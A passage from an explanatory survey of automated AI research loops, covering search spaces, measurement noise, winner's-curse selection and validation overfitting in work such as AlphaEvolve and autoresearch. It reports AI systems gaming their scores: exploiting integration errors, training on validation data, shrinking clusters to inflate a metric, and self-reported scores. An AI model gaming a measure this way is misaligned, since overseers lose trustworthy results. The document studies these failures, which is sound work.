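| Approach named | Once the search had narrowed | 41 | 13 | 9 | 1.01 |
| Approach and outline | Once the search had narrowed | 41 | 16 | 8 | 0.99 |

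Naming the expert's approach at the start made more runs worse than better. A model may follow the prompt's recommendation and still fail to write a fast kernel with that approach. The vague warning lets the model choose something it can implement, which might explain why the warning worked better. Relying on such warnings would be risky, though, because telling agents to change their approach made no measurable difference in Cai and colleagues' fork-and-flush runs.

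### Where published work misleads

The order in which an agent reads can affect what it concludes. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 200 questions from medical reviews, with about 16 studies available for each question. Every study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The agents searched for four rounds, with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, although the available studies were the same.

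This effect is partly mechanical, since an agent that reads only a few studies will mostly read those near the top of the list. But early documents also influence which queries the agent writes next and when it stops. The models tested, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, are small and old, and newer ones may be less affected. In a research loop, the first paper the agent reads may determine which family of methods it tries, much as an early high-scoring candidate does.

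The literature also has gaps. Researchers publish successes far more often than failures, so a survey may not reveal that several groups have already tried an idea and given up. Less popular methods get few papers or none. Models often know little about subjects that people have rarely written about, so retrieval may help least where a model's memory is weakest. Some useful work never reaches a journal or conference. The merged operation in llama.cpp came from code, and the related paper that Agon's survey found had been withdrawn from a conference because of incorrect references.

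A better result may exist even if a survey of published work doesn't find one. Agon's survey stopped when a round of searching found only one new paper, a sign that the search for papers had plateaued. Even a complete survey would cover only what people have tried and written down. Gideoni and colleagues list the best published results from before AlphaEvolve for nine mathematical problems, and AlphaEvolve improved on all nine. The smallest gain was less than 0.001%, on a problem about overlapping sets posed by Paul Erdős. The largest was about 1.4%, on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

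## How the search space limits every method that uses it

A survey can widen what an agent tries, but the setup still determines which candidates count. In autoresearch, the training text, the five-minute limit, the GPU and the measure stay fixed. In a mathematical search, someone has also fixed the form an answer must take, such as a list of three numbers. Changing any of these can change which candidate is best and how good it is.

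### How a time limit favours some sizes

A large network that would win after a day of training can lose under autoresearch's five-minute limit. A deliberately simple formula shows how the best size depends on the time allowed. Let N be the number of parameters and T the training time, with constants E, a and b:

loss = E + a/N + bN/T

The term a/N is the cost of having too small a network. The term bN/T is the cost of too little training, which grows with N because a larger network processes fewer tokens in the same time. The loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

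N = √(aT/b)

Quadrupling the training time therefore doubles the best network size. An eight-hour run is 96 times as long as a five-minute one, so its best network would be about ten times as large. Real networks follow more complicated curves, but experiments show a similar shift. *Pythia* (2026) trains models for time series, and the best of its five sizes moved from Tiny to Small to Medium as the budget rose from 10,000 to 30,000 to 50,000 updates per training stage. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports the same shift in networks that learn to simulate physics. When the time limit on one task rose from 12 to 36 hours, higher-capacity networks became competitive, and the best configuration had a batch size of 8 instead of 32 and less than half the learning rate.

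A longer time limit per candidate doesn't always lead to a better result, because it leaves time for fewer experiments. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) describes four searches for the smallest language model that scores below 2.0 bits per byte, each with 20 GPU-hours. The search that allowed 20 minutes per candidate completed 60 candidates and found a model with 123,272 parameters. The search that allowed 100 minutes completed 12 and found a model with 7.9 million. If a script may stop training early, the second search could also have produced the smaller model, so its regret was at least 7.7 million parameters. Each setting was tried only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

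### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the search method matters when the search space stays the same. They took nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's announcement and spent $20 on each with each of three methods, all using Gemini 2.5 models:

- **ShinkaEvolve** keeps a population of programs and evolves it for 500 to 800 generations.
- **Independent sampling** asks the model for programs again and again without showing it earlier ones.
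- **Sequential sampling** writes 20 programs at a time. From the second batch on, the prompt includes three programs from the previous batch, drawn at random from those that ran. After ten batches it starts again from scratch.

Neither sampling method favours programs with better scores, except when picking the final winner. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

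| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
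| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a repeat could change some of these comparisons.

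### The uncertainty inequality

On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at the same number. The problem concerns an even function f and its Fourier transform f̂, neither of which may be positive at zero. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The two distances cannot both be very small, because their product is always at least some constant C:

A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

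Nobody knows the exact value of C. Any permitted function gives an upper bound on it, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

AlphaEvolve and the other methods searched only functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂] × e^(−πx²)

where the H's are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)x. Each such function is its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply A(f)². The program supplies three of the four coefficients, and the condition f(0) = 0 fixes the last. Multiplying them all by the same positive number does not move the point where f stops being negative, so the search really covers only two dimensions. In such a small space, it is no surprise that very different methods agree.

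The earlier bound with this formulation was 0.3523, and every method improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then made two changes. They allowed eight coefficients instead of four, which added new functions while keeping all the old ones. They also rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors from large coefficients. The leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ, which is about 268 million for the highest polynomial they added. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Searching the old space had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and changing the formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

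Methods can therefore agree because they share a limit. Runs with other models also stopped at 0.3521 in the old space. These were OpenEvolve, another evolutionary system, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and all three methods that Gideoni and Gal (2026) ran with GPT-OSS 20B in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*. Because all of these runs shared a search space, their agreement was not evidence about C itself.

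The 0.3482 was not the limit either. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, including this one. They still multiplied a polynomial by a bell curve, but AlphaEvolve chose the positions of the polynomial's double roots (points where it touches zero without crossing) instead of its coefficients.

| What the search chose | Upper bound on C |
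|---|---|
| Four coefficients | 0.3521 |
| Eight coefficients | 0.3482 |
| Six double roots | 0.3283 |
| Twelve double roots | 0.3216 |

Mathematicians had already published the bound of 0.3283, so AlphaEvolve's original 0.3521 was the best known only among bounds that used its formulation. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) still lists the bound from twelve roots as the best known, but Georgiev and colleagues mention an unpublished bound of 0.3102 by other mathematicians. The best proven lower bound is 0.2025, so even 0.3102 may be well above C.

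### When the method still matters

Gideoni and colleagues also shrank the search space on purpose. When they limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached the same total of 2.514. Good packings without this limit total about 2.636 and have circles with radii up to about 0.13. The answer to the Erdős problem is a step function, and when they limited it to ten steps, all three methods reached 0.3824, compared with a best known value of 0.3809.

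They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. This holds for the uncertainty inequality, but their own table has exceptions. Every method's search space for the kissing problem included an arrangement of 604 spheres, yet none of the three found more than 438. For the second autocorrelation inequality, the search space allowed functions with any number of steps. Georgiev and colleagues later raised AlphaEvolve's result from 0.8962 to 0.961 by running it for longer, once it had found that gradient-based methods work well. Their best function had 50,000 steps.

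Gideoni and Gal found larger differences between methods when they ran the nine problems again with 5,000 programs per method. Their new method favours programs that score well but that the model was unlikely to write. It chooses the next parent from a batch with probability proportional to

R(x)^β / p(x)

where R(x) is the program's reward, p(x) is the probability that the model would write it, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. This method was best or tied for best on all nine problems. On the kissing problem it reached 582 spheres, compared with 566 for sequential sampling and 348 for independent sampling. The search method can matter a great deal when better candidates exist in the space but are hard to find.

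### Programming contests and machine-learning competitions

Gideoni and colleagues ran the same three methods on ten programming-contest problems, such as scheduling or routing tasks, whose exact optimum is usually impractical to find. Each method could write 50 programs per problem. Both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

The paper offers two possible explanations. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of writing a whole new one, which may waste some of its 50 attempts. It also builds each program on earlier ones, so a poor early choice can limit later programs. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

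The machine-learning test used ten Kaggle competitions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 hours on one GPU for each. It compared simple sampling with AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six competitions, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Both sampling methods needed an extra step to debug each program until it ran, because first drafts almost never did. Simple sampling was therefore competitive here only when the model had feedback from errors and, for the most part, from earlier programs.

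Evolution does better in tests with newer models. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) used Claude models on 84 optimization problems, most of them from contests. When the results were pooled, the evolutionary method FlashEvolve beat independent sampling by 0.65 standard deviations, but its lead was not statistically clear on two of the three benchmarks. It did not clearly beat independent refinement, a simpler method. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), evolution with Claude Haiku 4.5 beat independent sampling by 1 to 7% on circle packing and by 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem. The benefit of a more elaborate search seems to depend heavily on the task.

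### Can a space of programs have a limit?

One objection is that these systems search over code, and code can express any computation, so their search space should have no limit. But the evaluator scores a program's output, not everything the program could express. Let Y be the set of outputs the evaluator accepts, and s(y) the score of an output y. Then for any program p with an accepted output,

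score of p ≤ the best s(y) over all y in Y

In the uncertainty problem, Y contained only lists of three numbers. A program could run any optimization algorithm, including one that worked with eight coefficients, but it had to return three numbers. In autoresearch, Y is far larger because the evaluator accepts any working model that a script can train within the limits. But the agent can't add an hour of training or a better dataset, however well it writes code.

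The agent may also never try a better candidate that the evaluator would accept. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 on its own. After the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, it reached 2.6390 with a set that the evaluator would have accepted from the start.

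A reference solution can help distinguish these two cases. If the evaluator accepts it and scores it higher than the loop's winner, the search missed a better solution in its own space, as happened with the 604 spheres. If the solution doesn't fit the required format, as with a function that needs eight coefficients, no search of that space would have found it.

### How formulation affected AlphaEvolve

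The choice of formulation can also make the best result easier to find without changing what it is. At first, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write down mathematical objects directly, so each slow call to the language model produced one candidate. They later had it write programs that search for such objects within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. The program from one call could then test millions of objects, and the results were much better.

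The score matters for the same reason. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts touching cylinders gives no credit for near misses. Using a score based on the distances between the cylinders instead made the search faster and more successful.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). People chose how to formulate the problems, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

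### Systems that revise the formulation

Some newer systems do part of this work themselves. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite the equations that describe planning problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The same problem can have many equivalent descriptions, and a standard solver may handle one far faster than another. The best new descriptions made the solver up to 5.5 times faster. The system could not change the problem itself, because each description still had to produce the known optimal answers on a set of test problems.

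In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite its own search strategy when progress stalls. One of its tasks was to distribute AI models over GPUs. Refining a rule that always chose the least busy GPU soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as bin packing. EvoX scored 30.52, compared with 26.26 for the best of the other AI systems. The evaluator would have accepted bin-packing solutions from the start, so the new approach changed which solutions the system tried without expanding the set it could have tried.

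*Janus* (2026) evolves evaluators as well as algorithms. These evaluators use fewer resources than the real test and help choose which candidates to run it on. The system adjusts the evaluators to fit the real test's results, but the real test itself stays fixed.

Giving an agent more freedom over the formulation also makes its results harder to evaluate correctly. On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. They write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size.

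## When a better score is noise or a flaw in the measure

AlphaEvolve's irregular function was easy to reject because its score was impossible. A score that is too high but plausible is harder to notice. A candidate may win through a lucky measurement even though it is no better than the one it replaces. It may also score higher consistently, but on a measure that leaves out something the researchers need.

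Let f(x) be a candidate's true score and g(x) the quality the researchers want. The loop measures y = f(x) + noise and keeps the candidate with the highest y. Noise can make y high when f(x) is not, in which case the improvement is unreal. If the measure is flawed, a candidate can have a high f(x) without a high g(x), so the improvement is real but in the wrong quantity. Repeated measurements can expose the error caused by noise but not the one caused by a flawed measure.

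### Why the best of many measurements looks too good

Suppose 700 candidates all have the same true score, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One candidate will still have the highest measured score, simply because it had the luckiest error. For n errors ε₁ to εₙ, the expected value of the largest is limited by

E[max εᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any λ above zero, exp(λ max εᵢ) is one of the n numbers exp(λεᵢ), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of these numbers has an average of exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

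E[max εᵢ] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

With 700 candidates and σ = 0.001, the bound is 0.0036. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a closer approximation for independent errors, about 3.2σ, or 0.0032. The candidate with the best score therefore looks about 0.003 better than it is, even though all 700 are equally good.

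Noise of 0.001 bits per byte is plausible for small language models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates from repeated training runs that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. That is about 0.005 bits per token, or roughly 0.001 bits per byte if a token averages four or five bytes.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Testing 70,000 instead of 700 raises it from 0.0036 to 0.0047. Averaging four runs of every candidate halves the bound but takes four times the compute.

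The bound also applies when some candidates are better than others, because the error in the winner's score can't exceed the largest error in the search. The overnight autoresearch run of 126 experiments lowered bits per byte by 0.0282. If σ was 0.001, luck in training would account for at most 0.0031 of that on average, so most of the gain was real. But a single step can still be pure luck. The last improvement on the chart that Karpathy published with autoresearch came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137, which could not have changed the true score because the true score is an average over seeds.

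### How a lucky score blocks real improvements

A keep-if-better rule compares each new candidate with the best recorded score, including any luck in that score. Suppose the current script has a true loss of 0.9750 bits per byte, and the loop has measured it exactly. A new script with the same true loss happens to score 0.9720, so the loop keeps it. The next script is a real improvement, with a true loss of 0.9730, but if the loop measures it exactly, it will reject the script because 0.9730 is worse than the recorded 0.9720.

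If σ is 0.001, the improved script would have beaten the original 98% of the time. Now it has to beat 0.9720, and it has only a 16% chance of doing so. The loop will probably discard it, and the log will then show a failed idea and the start of a plateau. Measuring the lucky script again before the comparison would raise the improved script's chance to 92%.

The errors therefore change during a search. Early on, the score to beat is ordinary, so a lucky candidate can easily pass it. Each lucky win raises that score, until the loop mostly rejects improvements that are smaller than the luck in the recorded score.

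In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied the keep-if-better rule in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks included classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used.

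The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the real accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. In earlier exploratory runs, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to accept a rewrite that scored higher only by chance.

There is some evidence that lucky scores then raised the score later versions had to beat. With 16 questions, versions that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points predicted by a model of the noise with fresh questions. A higher score to beat would reduce the overstatement in this way, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In the one setting where they drew new selection questions every round, the final result did not improve.

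Stricter acceptance rules did not help either. One rule chose a winner on half the questions and required it to win on the other half too. It ended 1.6 points below plain keep-if-better, a difference that chance could explain. On question classification, a conventional significance test ended 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 points lower with another, because a rule strict enough to reject lucky candidates also rejects many real improvements.

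The main runs used Qwen2.5 models, but the problem also appeared with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. When its loops started from good instructions and used 16 questions, they reported gains of 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank queries. Real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question classification and did not change on bank queries.

### When the search learns the validation set

Repeated use of one validation set can inflate the score more than picking the best of many unrelated candidates. For example, suppose a validation set has 100 yes-or-no questions and a candidate is a list of 100 guesses, about half of them right. The loop changes one answer at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. After 100 experiments every answer is right, but the same list would get only about half of a new set of questions right.

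The best of 100 unrelated lists would score at most about 65% on average, by the formula above with σ = 5 points. The loop reaches 100% because each experiment reveals one answer and the next candidate uses it. The validation questions have become training data for the search, although no model has trained on them. Rerunning with new random seeds would not expose the problem, because the list scores 100% every time.

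An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) came close to this extreme. A coding agent searched for the best way to estimate a model's performance on 107 computer-use tasks by running only 32 of them. It used the results of six models to develop and validate its candidate methods. Over 34 candidates, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points. One held-out model is a small test, but the near-perfect validation accuracy did not carry over to it.

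Reusing a validation set often does much less harm when the set is large and the agent sees only scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, each with at least 5,000 validation examples, for tasks ranging from census predictions to language modelling. Validation results stayed close to held-out results, even in runs of up to several hundred iterations.

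Their explanation is that good training recipes have short descriptions. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning recipe in at most 32 tokens. At 38 of 41 points where a search had found a new best score, the fresh agent matched that score to within 5%. A few words about the network and the optimizer can't contain the answers to thousands of validation examples, so the recipe's success must come mostly from something other than fitting those answers.

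The same agents often trained on the validation examples when they could read them and were told to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents given a short description could not reproduce these gains.

A decline in test results during a long search can also come from inconsistent measurement. In *AIRA₂*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro agents enter machine-learning competitions. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, they ranked, on average, at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. With one fixed split and an external evaluator that hid the answers, their average rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th over the same period. Selecting the final entry on the examples that had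 guided the search worked almost as well as selecting it on unseen examples, so memorization was probably not the main problem.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found bugs that gave a candidate a perfect validation score regardless of the data. This is the worst case for a keep-if-better rule, because no later candidate can beat a perfect score.

### Scaffolds for a maths competition

Gideoni and colleagues found the same kind of error in searches for *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, up to ten times per question.

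Gideoni and colleagues used three methods to design the scaffolds: ShinkaEvolve, a similar system called ADAS, and independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each method tested about 50 to 90 scaffolds, running each one three times on the 2024 questions. The best scaffold was then tested on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they used simple majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

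All three winning scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points between validation and test, while majority voting lost only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would lower every scaffold's accuracy. But nobody had selected majority voting for a high validation score, so selection had not inflated that score. On the test questions, majority voting did better than all the scaffolds the searches had chosen.

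Selecting the best of several noisy scores could inflate the winner's score enough to explain the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take about 60 answers per question, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three answers. By the formula, the winner among 50 equally good scaffolds could then score up to 6.3 points too high on average.

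They then evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times. The validation accuracies fell, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single run of each.

Measuring every scaffold 60 times would cost 20 times as much as the usual three. Gideoni and colleagues instead propose an *evaluation cascade*:

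1. Test every candidate cheaply.
2. Choose the leading group, for example the top 20%.
3. Test only that group much more heavily, and pick the winner from those results.

They estimate that this takes half the resources of testing every candidate heavily. It works because a candidate that reached the leading group by luck is unlikely to be as lucky again. A good candidate with an unlucky first test can still drop out, so the leading group should not be too small. With a cascade and a more robust way of comparing results, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the test and performed about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

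A cascade that repeats the same questions reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but a scaffold can still do better on those 30 questions than it would on others. Testing for this requires new questions.

### A trading strategy meets its held-out test

It is especially easy to mistake noise for a good result in financial markets, because a researcher can test thousands of trading rules on the same price history. For this reason, Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, built an automated research loop with strict acceptance rules. A language model proposes strategies in a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code tests them.

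The main measure of success is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what an investor could earn on a safe asset. Investors usually scale the ratio to one year, and a value near 3 is exceptional.

Zhang divides the price history into three periods, for discovery, validation and a final held-out test. In each period, a strategy must pass every applicable rule:

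- It makes money after trading costs, and still does when the costs are higher.
- Its profit stays above zero at the lower end of the range obtained by resampling whole weeks of trades.
- It makes enough trades, over enough weeks, for the result to mean something.
- Its profits are reasonably stable over time.

A very high Sharpe ratio cannot make up for failing one of these. The system also rejects near-copies of earlier ideas, so the model can't keep making small changes to one number until it gets a good score by chance. It allows only one held-out test, and a crash counts as that test.

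In its thirteenth run, the model proposed a strategy that sold protection against a same-day fall in a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 stock index. The strategy traded only on Mondays and Tuesdays, when buyers were paying enough for the protection. The table shows profit as a percentage of the largest possible difference in payoff between the two options in each trade.

| Period | Trades | Average profit per trade | Sharpe ratio |
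|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 221 | 5.69% | 2.94 |
| Validation | 43 | 4.82% | 3.34 |
| Held-out test | 72 | 0.52% | 0.26 |

The strategy passed every rule in the first two periods and eight of nine in the held-out test. It failed the ninth because it lost money in one half of the held-out period, and Zhang rejected it. A loop that accepted any strategy with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have approved it.

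The strategy may still have had some value despite the fall. Validation and the held-out test each covered only about six months, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4. The true ratio could be well above 0.26, or market conditions could have changed. But the held-out result gives no good reason to believe the true ratio is near 3.

### Real gains in the wrong quantity

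Correcting for the number of trials does not fix a flawed measure. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, ran loops with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 and compared each winner's Sharpe ratio with what the best of that many trials might reach by luck. None of the models' strategies passed the full evaluation. But a strategy that Gencay deliberately gave access to future prices reached a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test for luck. It would win again on any price history that gave it the same access, so its advantage was not luck. It would also have passed a held-out test with the same leak. Gencay's remedy is to make future prices unavailable to the models.

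A candidate can also score well because of something real that it did not contribute. One of Zhang's strategies made an overnight bet on US stocks and passed every validation rule with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27. But 56% of its payoff came from the general rise of the market, and without that rise the lower estimate of its profit was below zero. In another search, buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise both passed the discovery rules. The condition was uninformative because buying at almost any time in that period was profitable.

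An average score can also improve while some of the cases it covers get worse. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had a GPT-5.5 agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The original model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions under certain conditions was an obvious fix, but it could also lower them in boreal forests, where large fires do occur.

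In one run, the agent produced an aggressive and a gentle version of the same fix:

| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version's global score was 0.0007 higher, a difference within the noise. It also made the predictions for boreal forests much worse, and that would still be true even if many repeats had confirmed the higher global score.

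An average can hide this. Suppose a global score is the plain average of 20 regional scores. If two boreal regions lose 0.10 and 0.07 while each of the other 18 gains 0.01, the average rises by 0.0005, and the two large losses are visible only in the regional scores.

Srinivasan and Paragiri therefore gave the final decision to a GPT-5.5 judge separate from the agent. A monitoring program collected the regional results and sent them to the judge, which rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentle one. They present this as one clear case and do not estimate how often such reversals happen.

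A regional breakdown can reveal damage only in the groups that someone chose to check. It also brings back the problem of noise, because the worst of many regions tends to look worse than it is. Here the boreal loss was more than 100 times the gap in global scores, and Srinivasan and Paragiri judged it well above the noise for a single region.

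## Whether an improvement holds outside the setting where it was found

Even an accurate score on the right measure describes only the setting where the loop measured it, such as a particular dataset, training time and machine. The nanochat changes still helped when Karpathy increased the model's depth from 12 layers to 24, but he had to train the larger model to find that out.

### Two meanings of "locally tuned"

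Calling a loop's result "locally tuned" can mean two things. The result may be close to the starting design because the loop never tried a very different one. Or it may fit one dataset, model size or machine and lose its advantage on others. A wider search in the same setting can reveal the first problem but not the second, which requires a test in another setting.

Let fₜ(x) be the true score of candidate x in a new setting t. Suppose a loop started from x₀ in some other setting and ended with b. Two quantities then matter:

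gain in t = fₜ(b) − fₜ(x₀)

regret in t = fₜ(best candidate for t) − fₜ(b)

Scores in the original setting don't determine a candidate's gain or regret in a new one, and a candidate can have a large gain and a large regret at once. For example, in the simple formula for how a network's loss depends on its size and training time, the ideal size for five minutes of training has zero regret at five minutes. If the same network trains for eight hours, its loss falls, but the part of the loss that a better choice of size could reduce is still almost five times as large as for the ideal eight-hour network.

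### Book recommendations at Amazon

Both meanings apply to a project at Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on the company's book recommendations. In the more expensive of two systems, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent rewrote the script that gives each book a list of 128 numbers, so that books likely to interest the same buyer are close together. The score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they have already bought.

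Four engineer-weeks of manual work had reached 3.79%. A loop that could change only the settings and architecture plateaued at 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the whole script stalled at 4.17%. Adding a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that repaired scripts before they ran raised the best score to 5.48%. When progress stopped again, another Opus 4.6 agent suggested that the problem was the input data, not the model, and proposed describing each book by the books people buy with it. The search eventually reached 6.90%. Much better scripts existed for the same task, so the plateaus at 4.17% and 5.48% were local in the first sense. The agents joined one after another in a single campaign, so the figures don't show how much each one contributed.

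The final 6.90% is 1.82 times the manual result, but it comes from the most favourable of 11 purchase dates. The average over those dates is 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual result, so about a quarter of the apparent gain depended on the date.

Nobody yet knows how useful the gain is in production. The "production scale" in the title refers to the size of the data and the training jobs, and all the results come from records of past purchases. Trials with customers were under way when Chandran and colleagues wrote the paper, but the paper reports no customer outcomes. A system can predict purchases better without increasing them, for example by recommending books that people would have bought anyway.

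The second system sorts books into clusters, and its score measures how similar the books in a cluster are. The loop raised the score from 0.348 to 0.735. Early design changes held up on a larger dataset, where the best score was 0.692, compared with 0.691 before. But the agent could raise the score just by making clusters smaller, until many contained a single book. None of the 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria for useful clusters.

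### A single outer test for materials

Chandran and colleagues checked one winning script on new dates. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Auto Research for Materials* and checked the choices that led to their winners. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro improve programs that predict material properties, such as stiffness, on ten standard tasks. Four tasks supply little more than a chemical formula, and the other six also supply the crystal structure.

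Separate searches covered separate kinds of change. One could alter only the features (quantities calculated from the formula or structure), another only the predictive model, and a third only the way the program encodes chemical elements. For the formula tasks, a fourth search could add training data. The procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside an outer test set for each task, which the agent never sees.
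2. Split the remaining data into five parts. Each candidate trains on four parts and predicts the fifth, in all five combinations, and the agent sees the average score.
3. After about 100 attempts, freeze the code of each search's winner.
4. For each task, use the inner scores to choose between the original program and the frozen winners.
5. Retrain all of them on the full training data and score them once on the outer test.

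After 701 attempts in total, the candidate chosen by inner score also did best on the outer test in nine of the ten tasks. Matching choices to outcomes at random would have produced 2.3 such tasks on average. The exception was a task about how easily materials separate into thin layers. The chosen features cut the error from 42.85 to 38.79 in the inner tests but raised it from 25.53 to 26.11 in the outer one. That outer test had only 128 materials, so the reversal may be due to chance.

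The outer test also changed the conclusion about one whole search, which would otherwise have counted as a small success. On the structure tasks, the new encoding of elements improved the inner score by 1.4% on average but made the outer result 3.0% worse.

Ning and colleagues report an average regret of only 0.23 percentage points. They compare each choice only with the other frozen candidates, so the figure leaves out better candidates that the loop never tried. For example, combining the winning features with the winning model reduced the average error on the six structure tasks by 26.3%, compared with 19.0% for the best single change. Ning and colleagues chose this combination after seeing the outer results, so the 26.3% is slightly weaker evidence than the other figures.

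The outer test uses different materials from the same datasets, so it is good evidence of whether an improvement holds for new examples of the same kind. The result could still differ with another data source or task.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic tested whether its agents' ideas still worked after larger changes to the setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The task is a stand-in for the future problem of people having to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

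The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chat replies was better, and the student learned from these imperfect labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on true labels − teacher's accuracy)

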